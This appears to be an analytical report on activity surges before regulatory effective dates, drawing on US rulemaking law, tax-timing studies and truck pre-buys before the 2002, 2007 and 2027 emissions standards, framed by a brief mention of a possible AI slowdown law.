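# Rushes before regulatory deadlines: cases from medicine, finance and emissions rules, and what they imply for an AI slowdown law

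## How an announced date produces a rush

Laws and regulations usually take effect some time after they are announced, on a date called the effective date. The notice period is the time between when people learn of a rule and its effective date. Many firms use this period to prepare to comply, but others use it to do what the rule will forbid, tax or make more expensive. A rush is activity above its normal level during the notice period, caused by the coming rule. For example, US trucking companies bought extra trucks before the 2007 diesel limits, and investors sold shares in 1986 before the tax on their gains rose. Economists have studied rushes most closely in taxation, where the records are good. The same mechanism would be relevant to an AI slowdown law, which would delay, cap or require permission for the training or use of the most capable AI models.

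### Effective dates, notice and grandfathering

Most US regulations are made under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites and considers comments, and then publishes a final version. The act requires the final version to be published at least 30 days before it takes effect (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). A later statute extends this to 60 days for major rules, broadly those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Firms that watch their regulator usually have much more notice than these minimums, because they learn what is coming from the proposal.

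*Presidential Memorandum Delaying Proposed and Pending Regulations* (1981), an opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, says the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect is meant to let private parties adjust their conduct and agencies correct their errors. The department's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) quotes the congressional committees behind the Act. They wanted people to have time to prepare "or to take any other action which the issuance of rules may prompt". Rushing to act before a rule takes effect is one such action, though the committees may not have had it in mind.

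US agencies may skip advance notice of a rule for "good cause" when the notice would defeat the rule's purpose. The Manual's example was financial controls that would fail if people heard of them in advance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, lists this ground first among the recurring reasons for skipping notice. The classic case is the 90-day freeze on US prices, rents and wages that began on August 15, 1971. In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths, Inc.* (1974), the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals accepted that notice of a freeze could have set off a "massive rush to raise prices".

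Courts have wanted more proof in other cases. In 1992 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission argued that advance notice of stricter permits would make developers rush environmentally damaging projects. The judges replied that a seller can change a price quickly but construction takes long planning, and that the commission had offered no evidence that developers could beat the date. Another appeals court twice rejected the claim that advance notice of new asylum procedures would cause a surge at the border. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that advance notice will often, perhaps always, cause some temporary increase in the conduct at issue, and that if this were enough to justify skipping notice, agencies would hardly ever have to give it. It also seems sensible for a forecaster to expect some response to almost any announced date, but to require evidence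 before predicting a large one.

Whether a rush makes sense depends on what the rule exempts. Grandfathering means leaving things made, sold or begun before the effective date under the old rule. The qualifying act is what a person must do before that date to be exempt, such as completing a sale, filing a form or starting construction. In *DeRieux*, the court had to decide which act qualified. The Atlanta Falcons, a football club, had raised ticket prices in January 1971 and then played five home games during the freeze. The club had sold 217,151 of the tickets for those games before August 15 and only 45,601 afterwards. Treating the sale as the qualifying act would have exempted more than four-fifths of the tickets, but the court held that the game itself had to come before the freeze. None of the tickets were exempt, and the club had to refund the increases, worth $407,912. Under that reading,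 sellers who knew of the freeze beforehand would have gained nothing by selling tickets early.

### Three kinds of deadline

A compliance date is the day from which a firm's products or conduct must meet a new standard. Acting before that date to avoid the standard takes physical work, such as building, buying or burning something, which requires factories, fuel or labour.

A filing deadline only requires people to submit a petition or application by a certain day, either to keep the old terms or to stay on the market while officials decide. Filing is faster than manufacturing, so submissions can bunch in the last days before the deadline. The office that receives them may take years to work through the backlog.

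A decision deadline binds the regulator, who must approve, refuse or write a rule by a given day. Officials hurry their own work rather than trying to escape a rule, and the worry is more about how carefully they work than how much they produce. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1981 budget law that required an office with three full-time employees to write several complicated rules within a limited period. An appeals court let the office skip public comment, though it said that neither the deadline nor the short staffing alone would have justified this. A change of president works as a similar, informal deadline, since outgoing administrations may speed up rulemaking before they lose the power to finish it.

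One law can set a deadline for products to comply, an earlier one for applications, and a third for the agency to answer those applications.

### Five factors and a worked example

Five factors should govern the size of a rush:

1. The gain from beating the date: the price rise, tax or prohibition that early action avoids.
2. The cost of acting early, which usually grows with every month between the early act and the time a person would otherwise have acted.
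3. Spare capacity, meaning how much extra the factories, lawyers or offices involved can handle before the date.
4. How firmly people believe that the rule will arrive, in its announced form and on its announced day.
5. How cheap the qualifying act is. A signature may secure the old terms in one case and a finished ship in another.

An invented example shows how they combine. A truck costs $150,000, and a buyer who borrows at 8% a year pays $1,000 a month in interest. A new standard will add $8,000 to the price. Buying before the standard takes effect saves that $8,000 but costs $1,000 in interest for each month the purchase is moved forward, so the buyer breaks even at eight months.

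Suppose that buyers normally purchase 14,000 trucks a month. Those due to buy in the eight months after the effective date could gain, or at least break even, by buying just before it, so up to 112,000 purchases could move. But they could all move only if factories delivered eight months' worth of extra trucks just before the date. If factories can build only 4,000 extra trucks a month, far fewer purchases will move. Buying a truck eight months early saves nothing, so the extra building is worthwhile for about seven months, which yields 28,000 trucks. A forecast based only on the buyers' break-even point would therefore be four times too high. Orders might well reach 112,000, since buyers can order more trucks than factories can build.

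By the same arithmetic, the rush shrinks when buyers doubt that the rule will arrive on time. A buyer who gives it an even chance expects to save $4,000 by buying early, which pays for four months of interest. The period when building early is worthwhile shrinks to three months, and the rush shrinks to 12,000 trucks. Such doubts are reasonable. In January 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that a new president could postpone even final rules by 60 days if they had not yet taken effect. In March 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would reconsider its coming emission rules for trucks. Clean Trucking's *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025) reported that a rollback would weaken the expected pre-buy, the trucking industry's term for purchases made early to avoid a new standard.

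The gain from buying early can also be negative. US rules for 2014 trucks raised the price by about $6,000, but no rush followed. Truckinginfo's *Environmental group says no evidence of truck prebuys* offers an explanation based on fuel savings of some 2,900 gallons a year for a new truck driven 100,000 miles annually. A haulier who compared those savings with the higher price would wait for the new truck.

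### Timing and announced taxes

Tax changes make good tests because they take effect on a fixed date and people can often act beforehand with just a sale or a signature. The best-known test is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which raised the top tax rate on long-term capital gains from 20% to 28% from January 1987. Congress passed it in September, and Bolster, Lindsey and Mitrusi note in *Tax-Induced Trading* (1989) that the gap gave investors ample opportunity to adjust. The gains that taxpayers realised by selling assets rose 96.3% over 1985, a figure that Slemrod (1996), in *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*, counted among "the stuff of legend". The increase equalled about eleven and a half months of gains at the 1985 rate. This probably overstates the rush, since the previous year is a crude baseline when share prices also move.

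The 1986 surge was compelling evidence that much of the response to a change in capital gains tax rates is temporary. Before 1990, economists' estimates of how far realised gains fall when the tax rate rises by one percent ranged from 0.3 percent to almost 3.8 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2019). Many of the high estimates reflected people choosing to sell in a year when their rate was low. Later estimates of the permanent response were considerably lower. In *Tax Reform and Realizations of Capital Gains in 1986*, Burman, Clausing and O'Hare (1994) built a model of responses to temporary rates, tested it on the tax authority's records of asset sales, and found those responses "dramatic".

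Drawing on this and other work, Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, ranked the ways people respond to tax changes. They respond most by changing the timing of transactions, then by relabelling income or shifting it between tax categories, and much less by changing how much they work, save or invest. Timing effects also appear in marriages, births and, around changes in the US estate tax, deaths, although some of the effect on deaths may come from families changing the date they report.

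Executive pay clearly shows the fifth factor, how easy the qualifying act is. Goolsbee's *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* followed several thousand US corporate executives from 1991 to 1995, a period that included a rise in the top income tax rates in 1993. Their taxable income fell, almost entirely because they had taken income earlier. The short-run elasticity (the percentage change in taxable income for a one percent change in the share of each dollar that the earner keeps) exceeded one. After a year it was at most 0.4, and Goolsbee thought it was probably close to zero. Nearly all of the response came from executives who exercised stock options, rights to buy their company's shares at a fixed price, in the year before the increase. An executive can do that on any convenient day. Executives without options responded one-sixth as much, according to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation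 Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. Both groups faced the same tax change, but those with options could move their income more easily.

Even this result is weaker than it first appeared. In *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, Hall and Liebman (2000) reproduced it with their own data but found no such shifting around the two big US tax reforms of the 1980s. Those reforms cut the top income tax rates, so the incentive was to delay income instead of hurrying it, but a strong tendency to time income around tax changes should have shown up either way. They also found that much of the unusual wave of option exercises in 1992 came from a rising stock market, so some of the apparent rush would have happened even if no tax change had been expected.

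### How researchers measure a rush

That last finding reflects a problem with estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. Excess activity is actual activity minus the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it in several ways.

One way to estimate what sales would have been without a rush is to predict them from past data. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted monthly heavy-truck sales from oil prices, national income, the year and the season. They attributed the gap between actual and predicted sales around the effective date to anticipation. The weakness of this method is that the gap also includes the effects of anything else unusual in those months.

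Another method is to compare with people or products that the change affected less. In 2009 the US government's two-month Cash for Clunkers scheme paid owners to trade in old cars with high fuel consumption. Although this was a subsidy, its end date created the same kind of incentive to act before a deadline. Mian and Sufi, in *The effects of fiscal stimulus*, compared cities that had many eligible cars with cities that had few, and estimated that the scheme led to 370,000 extra purchases. Hoekstra and Puller, in *Cash for Corollas*, compared households just on either side of the eligibility limit. They found that nearly 60% of the subsidies went to households that would have bought in those two months anyway, so a count of subsidised sales would have greatly overstated the rush.

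A third approach is to look for bunching, an unusually high number of transactions just on one side of a date and an unusually low number on the other. Löffler and Wogh (2025), in *Supporting Young Homebuyers*, found bunching around the key dates of a tax exemption for young buyers. Transactions rose substantially, but overall home ownership hardly changed.

The hollow matters as much as the peak. Pull-forward is the part of a rush that would have happened later anyway, and added activity is the part that would never have happened without the deadline. Every pulled-forward purchase leaves a gap later on; an added one leaves none. So, in the simplest case,

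added activity = excess before the date − shortfall after it.

If the invented truck market sells 28,000 more trucks than normal before the date and 21,000 fewer afterwards, 7,000 sales were added and the other 21,000 were only moved earlier. For Cash for Clunkers, the shortfall over the next ten months cancelled most of the 370,000 extra purchases, and Hoekstra and Puller found that the scheme had brought purchases forward by no more than eight months. Truck sales also spiked before 2007 and then slumped, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, describe the slump as symmetric with the spike.

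The subtraction gives the wrong answer when the rule itself has a lasting effect on sales. Suppose the new truck's higher price permanently cuts normal sales from 14,000 a month to 13,500. Over a year that removes another 6,000 trucks, so the shortfall becomes 27,000 and the rush appears to have added 1,000 trucks instead of 7,000. Conversely, an analyst who blames the whole slump on the standard will overstate how much it hurts sales. Tracking sales for longer helps separate the two effects, because the drop caused by early buying fades while the rule's direct effect remains. An analyst who stops too early may see only part of that drop and mistake early purchases for additional ones.

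The British stamp duty holiday of 2008–09, which temporarily lifted a 1% tax on the purchase of some cheaper homes, shows how much these choices matter. Besley, Meads and Surico (2014), in *The incidence of transaction taxes*, estimated that it raised sales of the affected properties by around 8%, and that most of the effect reversed soon after the tax came back. Best and Kleven (2018), in *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes*, put the increase at 20% and found that less than half of it reversed. They compared homes inside the tax-free price range with homes outside it, after correcting for buyers who had moved from one range to the other, a method explained in Microeconomic Insights' *The surprising power of tax stimulus to the housing market*. The first study implies that the holiday mostly changed the timing of sales, while the second implies that more than half of the increase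 was added activity. Both studies are careful, and it would be rash to treat either figure as the normal effect of a deadline in another field.

Whether a rush shows up also depends on what is measured. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production was up by 20% to 23% in the last six months before an earlier US diesel standard, which the government had brought forward from 2004. The increase equalled 1.2 to 1.4 months of normal output. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared truck making with car and light-truck making and found no evidence that pre-buying affected manufacturing employment around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014. Both results can be right, because a factory can raise output through overtime while barely changing the number of people it employs.

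### Why the known cases overstate the usual size

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins argue that some form of anticipation should appear whenever a rule brings an abrupt change and people can alter the timing of what they do. That is a modest claim, but the literature gives a stronger impression because economists study events like a near-doubling of capital gains and have little reason to write about a date that passes with sales on trend. Hall and Liebman found the lack of response to the tax reforms of the 1980s only because they were checking a positive result from the 1990s, and people discussed the lack of a rush before the 2014 truck rules mainly because they were arguing about the next standard.

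US federal agencies issue between 3,000 and 4,000 rules a year, according to a count cited by the Congressional Research Service. Most are minor and give people little reason to hurry, but even the costly ones have produced few well-documented rushes. The share of important rules that set off a large rush is unknown, and it cannot be estimated from a list of famous cases. Those cases are more useful for learning how the five factors work than for estimating how often they occur together.

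A smaller bias runs in the opposite direction. Where officials expect the worst rush, they may give no notice, as with the price freeze of 1971, so there is no rush to measure. The record therefore lacks some of the cases most likely to have produced a large rush, along with a great many in which little happened. The uneventful cases are surely far more numerous, so a forecaster who knows only that a rule has a date should start with an estimate well below the responses in the celebrated cases, and raise it when the gain is large, the qualifying act takes little money or effort, and there is capacity to carry it out.

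## Truck purchases before the 2007 US diesel limits

Studies of pre-buying cite the truck standard that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set for model year 2007 more than any other. EPA issued it in January 2001, giving the industry six years' notice. The limit on particulates (soot) fell from 0.1 to 0.01 grams per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of the work an engine does. The limit on nitrogen oxides fell from 2.4 to 0.2 grams in stages. Half of the engines sold from 2007 to 2009 had to meet the new limit, and all of them had to from 2010. Because the rules let manufacturers average emissions across their engines, most built every engine to about 1.2 grams until 2010. The main new technology in 2007 was a soot filter in the exhaust.

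A large truck cost about $96,000. EPA expected the standard to add $3,230, or about 3%, to the price in the early years and $4,600 to the cost of running the truck over its life. Manufacturers and industry analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, or 7% to 10%. Grandfathering depended on when the engine was built, so dealers could still sell a truck after January 1, 2007 if its engine dated from before then.

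### The October 2002 deadline

Trucking companies had faced a similar change a few years earlier. In 1998 EPA found that manufacturers had sold 1.3 million engines with software that weakened the pollution controls during highway driving. To settle the case, the manufacturers agreed to meet the 2004 standard by October 2002, fifteen months early. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, several fleets received their first test engines only in the first half of 2002, too late, in their view, to test them properly. The fleets expected the new engines to add $1,500 to $6,000 to the price of a truck and to cut fuel economy by 2% to 10%.

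Four of the ten large trucking companies that GAO contacted each bought between 840 and 5,000 extra trucks with old engines. Two others avoided the new engines by extending their leases, one by buying from a manufacturer that the early deadline did not bind, and one by buying from a manufacturer that paid penalties to keep selling engines that missed the standard. Only two bought the new engines in significant numbers.

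GAO estimated the size of the rush by modelling production of Class 8 trucks, the largest class, using economic growth and fuel prices. It estimated that the deadline accounted for 19,000 to 24,000 trucks, or about 1.5 to 2.1 months of normal output, out of the 93,000 built from April to September 2002. Lam and Bausell's slightly smaller estimate for the same six months uses almost the same data, so it adds little independent support.

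Factory capacity limited this rush. Engine manufacturers hired hundreds of temporary workers and ran production lines around the clock, and all five that GAO contacted said the pre-buy could have been much larger if they had been able to fill the orders. Demand then collapsed and stayed low until 2003. One trucking company reported that its surplus trucks cost it $16.3 million in revenue, or 29%, in the first quarter of that year.

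### Forecasts and sales

The industry forecast the next rush in advance. Nine of GAO's ten trucking companies expected hauliers to pre-buy again before 2007, and in larger numbers. FleetOwner's *Truck sales off in 2007* (2006) reported that four economists on an industry panel in January 2006 agreed that a pre-buy would lift North American sales of Class 8 trucks to just under 340,000 that year, and that they would then drop to about 223,000. Work Truck's *New Emissions Rules Promise Disruption in Truck Sales* (2006) reported that a month later Kenny Vieth of the forecasting firm ACT Research projected that production would reach 358,000 and then fall by 42%. The chief executive of Mack Trucks told Transport Topics (2006) that the pre-buy had already started, and called a drop of 30% to 35% in 2007 the worst case.

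US sales of Class 8 trucks reached a record 284,008 in 2006. *Class 8 Truck Sales Plunge in April* (Fischer, 2007) reports that sales in April 2007 were 45% lower than a year earlier, the steepest such fall in six years. Sales in the first half of 2007 came to 87,300, according to *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022), a study by the consultancy ERM for three environmental groups. At that rate, annual sales would be 39% below 2006, so the drop was worse than Mack's worst case and close to Vieth's forecast, though Vieth was forecasting production for the whole continent.

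The industry had known the date since 2001, but most of the buying seems to have come in the last year or so before it. Large for-hire carriers did most of it. An analyst quoted in *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) explained that the cost of equipment matters most to those carriers' profits, that smaller fleets may have lacked the capital, and that early buying makes little sense for companies that keep a truck for ten years or more. Experience also made some buyers more cautious. The head of Maverick Transportation, a carrier, said the company had "jumped in with both feet" at the previous change and was now keeping closer to its usual schedule.

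### A model of the rush

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins explain the rush with a model of many competing hauliers. A new truck costs M. It earns the freight rate P, which falls as the number of trucks on the road, Q, rises. Its running cost C(t) climbs as it ages, and the owner discounts future money at a rate r. Over a life of T years, the truck's profit is

Π = ∫₀ᵀ (P(Q(t)) − C(t)) e^(−rt) dt − M

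Hauliers keep buying trucks until this profit falls to zero. They retire a truck when its running cost rises to equal what it earns, P = C(T).

If a rule unexpectedly raises M, the price of a new truck, new trucks no longer earn back their price at the old freight rate. Owners stop replacing trucks that retire, so the fleet shrinks and the freight rate rises until new trucks are worth buying again. The rate settles higher by about r/(1 − e^(−rT)) a year for each extra dollar on the price, where r is the discount rate and T is a truck's life in years. With a discount rate of 8% and a ten-year life, both invented for illustration, a truck that costs $10,000 more has to earn about $1,450 more a year. Anyone who bought just before the rule earns the higher rate without having paid the higher price.

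If hauliers see the rule coming, they all want this windfall and buy extra trucks before the date. The extra trucks compete for the same freight and push the rate down. Hauliers keep buying until the losses from low rates in the first years cancel the gains from high rates later, after discounting. At that point a pre-bought truck is worth only what it cost, so nobody gains by adding another. Competition between buyers therefore limits how many trucks they add in this model, whereas interest limited how early each buyer would act in the previous section's break-even example.

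Three predictions follow. A larger price rise produces a larger rush. The buying should come just before the date, since a truck bought earlier earns less over its life. And every extra truck bought before the date means one fewer bought afterwards, because the market ends up with the same number of trucks whether or not anyone foresaw the rule.

Reports from 2006 support the model's account of freight rates. The carrier Werner Enterprises said that early truck purchases had upset the balance of supply and demand in the second half of that year, and Smith and Lockridge report that the extra capacity lowered rates for freight hauled without a contract. The model's assumption that manufacturers can deliver any number of trucks without raising the price is less realistic. It was plainly untrue in 2002, and if it was also untrue in 2006, some of the windfall would have remained and the rush would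 have been smaller than the model predicts.

### Estimating the size from monthly sales

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins then looked for the rush in monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks from 1991 to 2015. They compared sales in the seven months on either side of July 2007 with the predictions of the regression in the previous section. Sales were about 4,450 trucks a month above the prediction before July and about 5,200 a month below it afterwards, against an average of 14,367 a month over the whole period. The statistical margin on the first figure is about 2,600 to 6,300. The published 2018 version of the paper puts the total at 31,164 extra trucks, or 2.2 months of normal sales, which is seven times the working paper's monthly figure of 4,452.

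The estimate depends heavily on how many months the researchers count as "before" and "after":

| Months counted on each side | Extra sales a month before | Missing sales a month after | Total extra sales before | Before-to-after drop, a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,209 | 6,763 | 16,836 | 10,972 |
| 5 | 2,248 | 9,507 | 11,240 | 11,755 |
| 6 | 7,376 | 4,005 | 44,256 | 11,381 |
| 7 | 4,480 | 5,215 | 31,360 | 9,695 |
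| 8 | 4,082 | 4,925 | 32,656 | 9,007 |

Estimates of the total number of extra trucks range from 11,240 to 44,256, or 0.8 to 3.1 months of normal sales. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins call their results generally consistent, and suggest that the five- and six-month versions stand out because those months coincide closely with extreme oil price movements.

A simpler explanation is probably that the baseline, the level the regression treats as normal for 2007, changes with the window. The drop from before to after, in the last column, is fairly stable. The regression has a separate term for each calendar year, which allows average sales to differ between years for any reason. With a six-month window, every month of 2007 except July falls either before or after, so July largely sets the baseline. With a five-month window, January also helps set it. Sales averaged about 17,000 in the first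 three months of the year, so including January would raise the baseline, shrink the excess and deepen the slump, as the table shows.

The yearly terms also cause the figure of 31,164 to leave out most of the buying in 2006, when the industry said the pre-buy was happening. Sales averaged 23,667 a month that year, and the 2006 term absorbs most of what national income and oil prices do not explain about them, including any rush that raised sales throughout the year. The figure therefore comes mostly from comparing early 2007 with late 2007.

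The match between the spike and the slump is also weaker evidence of full pull-forward than it looks. In one version of the test, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins first predict sales and then study the errors. Because the prediction includes a term for each year, the errors must add up to zero within every calendar year, so an excess in early 2007 requires a shortfall later that year, whether or not anyone moved a purchase. The version behind the 31,164 figure does not have this constraint, but it relies on the same unsteady baseline. Full pull-forward is a reasonable expectation, but these data do not establish it.

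Oil prices may also explain some of the slump, since the real price rose by 66% in 2007 and expensive fuel discourages people from buying trucks. When Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins let the effect of oil change after 2001, their estimates fell only a little, to 3,929 extra sales a month before the limits and 4,620 fewer after. Another check, which left 2007 out when estimating the effect of oil, is hard to use. They write in the working paper that the estimates change markedly, but their table shows the same numbers as for the original version. They conclude that they cannot fully separate the effects of oil and anticipation.

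### January, April or July

The working paper gives July 2007 as the month the standard took effect. The published version kept that date and the seven-month windows, according to Freeman and colleagues' summary. But the standard applied to engines from January 1, 2007, and the six-month difference matters when comparing sales before and after it took effect.

Sales did not fall at once because buyers were still working through leftover stock in early 2007. Smith and Lockridge quote an analyst who said that at the end of 2006 there were about 40,000 old-type engines in the supply chain and a little more than 59,000 Class 8 trucks in inventory. Fischer quotes a market analyst who said the April figures confirmed that the pre-buy was over and that only scattered dealers still had trucks with 2006 engines.

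The rule applied to engine builders from January, but most truck buyers could still avoid the new engines until about April. The main estimate counts May and June as part of the rush, so its July cutoff matches neither date. Sales in those two months averaged about 11,400 a month, well below the long-run average, and were high only compared with the even weaker months that followed.

This also helps explain an apparent contradiction between studies. A 2021 analysis for EPA found that Class 8 sales in the first half of 2007 were 15% lower than expected, while Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found them higher than expected. Freeman and colleagues regard the disagreement as a reason to doubt both, but the studies used different baselines. The EPA analysis had no yearly terms, so it compared those months with the sales that economic conditions would normally produce. The other study compared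 them mainly with the rest of 2007. Sales can easily be low for the state of the economy and still be higher than in the rest of the year.

### Other estimates

Smith and Lockridge report that industry analysts put the pre-buy at around 55,000 trucks in early 2007. Their article also gives a figure of 100,000, which is the sum of the unsold trucks and engines just described. Some of that stock existed because of the rush, but dealers and factories always hold stock, so the total does not measure excess activity.

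The consultancy NERA produced a much larger estimate in 2008. NADA, the dealers' association, cites it as 104,077 extra trucks, while Freeman and colleagues give 119,072 over two years. NERA compared actual sales with a baseline that grew by 2% a year from 1995, so its method counts extra sales from almost any economic boom as part of the rush. Sales in 2006 alone exceeded the 1991–2015 average by about 112,000, and the standard probably caused far fewer extra sales than that. Freight had been growing, and hauliers had put off buying after the 2001 recession, when sales fell by a third in one year.

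| Deadline and source | Extra trucks | Months of normal activity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002, GAO | 19,000–24,000 | 1.5–2.1 |
| 2007, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | 31,164 | 2.2 |
| 2007, analysts in Smith and Lockridge | about 55,000 | 3.8 |
| 2007, NERA as cited by NADA and by Freeman and colleagues | 104,077–119,072 | 7.2–8.3 |

ACT Research later estimated 147,000 over 21 months, but that figure covers a wider range of trucks and is not comparable with the others. A range of two to four months of normal sales seems the most defensible for 2007. The analysts' estimate of 55,000 covers the right year but has no published method, while the lower estimate has a clear method but misses much of 2006.

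### The case against a pre-buy

The ERM study is the most serious attempt to show that the standards had no such effect. Its sponsors, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted stricter truck standards, and the truck makers who warned of lost jobs had an equally obvious interest. The study's design still deserves attention. In it, Freeman and colleagues compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standards did not cover, from 1992 to 2019. Anything that affected all vehicles alike, such as a general downturn, should cancel out. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered and rejected cars as a comparison because oil prices and the economy affect car and truck buyers differently.

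In the six months before January 2007, sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38% higher than the comparison predicted, and production was 65% higher. Employment was 6% higher, too little to distinguish from chance. In the six months after, none of the three measures differed significantly from the prediction. Freeman and colleagues argue that a pre-buy only moves purchases earlier, so sales must slump afterward, and a rise without a slump must have another cause. The employment result held up in every version of the analysis they tried. It is reasonable evidence against the claim that such standards cause mass hiring and then mass layoffs across the industry, although GAO heard from individual manufacturers that had done both in 2002–03.

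The argument that no slump followed is less convincing, because Freeman and colleagues find one when they look at Class 8 trucks alone. Sales of those trucks were 45% above the prediction in 2006 and 23% below it in 2007, both statistically significant. Including medium trucks, which the pre-buy affected less, had diluted the pattern. Freeman and colleagues object that sales fell only in the second half of 2007, and that a pre-buy would not leave a gap of about six months. But one would expect a gap of roughly that length if buyers were still working through 100,000 old-type trucks and engines. Production is harder to reconcile with a pre-buy, because it was only 1% below the prediction over the whole of 2007, although this figure also includes medium trucks.

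Freeman and colleagues' other explanation for the slump is the recession that began around the start of 2008. Heavy-truck sales have peaked well before every US recession since the early 1970s, because companies postpone large purchases when they expect trouble. Car buyers, who are mostly households, react later, so comparing truck sales with car sales would not remove this effect. This effect probably accounted for part of the slump. Freight was already weak in late 2006, when the head of Swift Transportation blamed the weakness on housing, the car industry and the pre-buy.

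The whole episode is much harder to attribute to the recession. In 2004 trucking companies predicted a rush, and in January 2006 economists predicted both the boom and the drop. Both expected this because of the standard, and both made their predictions before the recession began. The drop in April 2007 also came just as the old engines ran out. NRDC's *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards* points out that car sales slumped in the same years without a new standard. That argument fails because the study NRDC itself commissioned had already allowed for the fall in car sales and still found Class 8 sales well below the prediction.

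### The standards of 2004, 2010 and 2014

Freeman and colleagues found no pre-buy around the other three standards either. For the 2004 standard, which took effect in October 2002, truck sales were 21% below the prediction in the six months before and 23% below in the six months after. This may not conflict with GAO's estimate, which compared truck production in mid-2002 with the level that growth and fuel prices at the time would suggest. Production had been falling since April 2000, and a rush during that slump could still have left truck sales lower than car sales would normally predict. But Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins also found no strong effect in 2002, so the evidence for a rush that year is weaker than the evidence for one before the 2007 limits.

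The 2010 limits required another new exhaust system and a chemical that drivers had to keep refilling, which gave buyers good reason to buy early. Yet sales were 24% below the prediction both before and after the date. Vieth told Truckinginfo that fleets had been willing to pre-buy but were not making money and could not get credit in the recession. NADA reports heavy orders for the older trucks during 2009. If so, those orders did not lead to enough sales to raise the total.

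Truck sales did not change significantly before or after the 2014 standard took effect, and Vieth, who dismissed most of the ERM study, agrees that there was no pre-buy. The standard limited greenhouse gases, so the new trucks saved fuel. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins' model, the reason to buy early disappears when lower running costs outweigh the higher price. They expected no pre-buy before the next round of greenhouse gas standards for the same reason.

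### Effects on pollution

A rush to buy trucks before a deadline keeps dirtier engines on the road, but it also leads owners to scrap older trucks early, which reduces the damage. In the model, the extra trucks lower the freight rate and make the oldest trucks, usually the most polluting ones, unprofitable to run. Fewer trucks are scrapped than added, because the freight rate falls only if the fleet grows. In the first years, the net effect is the added trucks' emissions minus what the scrapped trucks would have emitted, so total pollution can fall if the scrapped trucks were dirty enough. That benefit ends once owners would have retired the old trucks anyway. From then on, each pre-bought truck pollutes more than the cleaner one its owner would otherwise have bought, until it is scrapped. Theory alone cannot settle whether the total effect is good or bad.

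The published paper estimates up to $118 million in environmental damage over the lives of the 31,164 trucks, or about $3,800 per truck. EPA expected the standard to bring benefits of about $70 billion as of 2030. Even if the rush was three times as large as estimated, the damage would be about 0.5% of those benefits.

*A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025), from the research institute Resources for the Future, reran EPA's emissions model with data on what had happened by 2022. EPA had underestimated nitrogen oxide emissions by 0.71 million tons with the standard and by 0.59 million tons without it. The largest error came from assuming that owners would scrap old trucks sooner than they did. This led EPA to underestimate the standard's emission reductions by 0.52 million tons, but mistakes about how far trucks of different ages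 would travel nearly cancelled this out. EPA's errors about truck sales had only minor effects.

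## Forecasts and orders before the 2027 US truck standard

EPA adopted the US truck standard for model year 2027 on December 20, 2022, according to its *Final Rule and Related Materials for Control of Air Pollution*. That gave the industry just over four years' notice and gave forecasters time to predict a rush. The standard cuts the limit on nitrogen oxides from 200 milligrams per horsepower-hour to 35. In its original form, it also required manufacturers to guarantee the emission controls on the largest engines for 450,000 miles instead of 100,000.

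### Predictions of a record pre-buy

In September 2022, while the rule was still a proposal, ACT Research forecast the largest pre-buy ever, starting in 2025 or 2026. ACT's president, Kenny Vieth, explained in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Is the Largest Truck Prebuy Ever on the Horizon?* (2022) that new exhaust technology would add about $5,000 to the price of a truck and longer warranties another $10,000 to $15,000. With taxes and fees, the total increase would be $20,000 to $25,000. This would give fleets a reason to buy early, and ACT expected a peak in freight profits to give them the money to do it. According to the Canadian Trucking Alliance's *New EPA Standards to Potentially Drive Largest Prebuy Ever*, Vieth cautioned that the size of the pre-buy would depend on the economy in 2025–26 and on whether suppliers could meet the demand.

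Part of this forecast was weak even without hindsight. Vieth expected the 2027 trucks to get 20% better fuel economy over their lives, but thought this would not help much with the purchase price. For a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year at 7 miles per gallon, that improvement would save about 2,400 gallons a year, which at $4 a gallon would repay $25,000 in under three years. Savings of about that size are one explanation for why there was no rush in 2014, so a haulier who believed both of Vieth's figures had little reason to hurry.

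By April 2024 the expected price rise had grown to roughly $30,000, according to Truck News' *Planning for a pre-buy*. Vieth saw a strong case that the pre-buy would be bigger than the one before 2007. ACT put that earlier pre-buy at about 100,000 trucks, well above what the better evidence for that year supports. Volvo Trucks expected early buying to begin in late 2024, followed by a record year in 2026 and a big dip in 2027.

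FTR, a rival forecaster, declined to predict a pre-buy. Avery Vise, its vice-president for trucking, said one could be significant but nobody could be certain. He pointed out that orders in March 2024 were too low even to replace ageing trucks, and doubted that factories could build many more. ACT, by contrast, thought companies hauling their own goods might already be pre-buying, because tractor orders were running at record rates while for-hire carriers' profits suffered.

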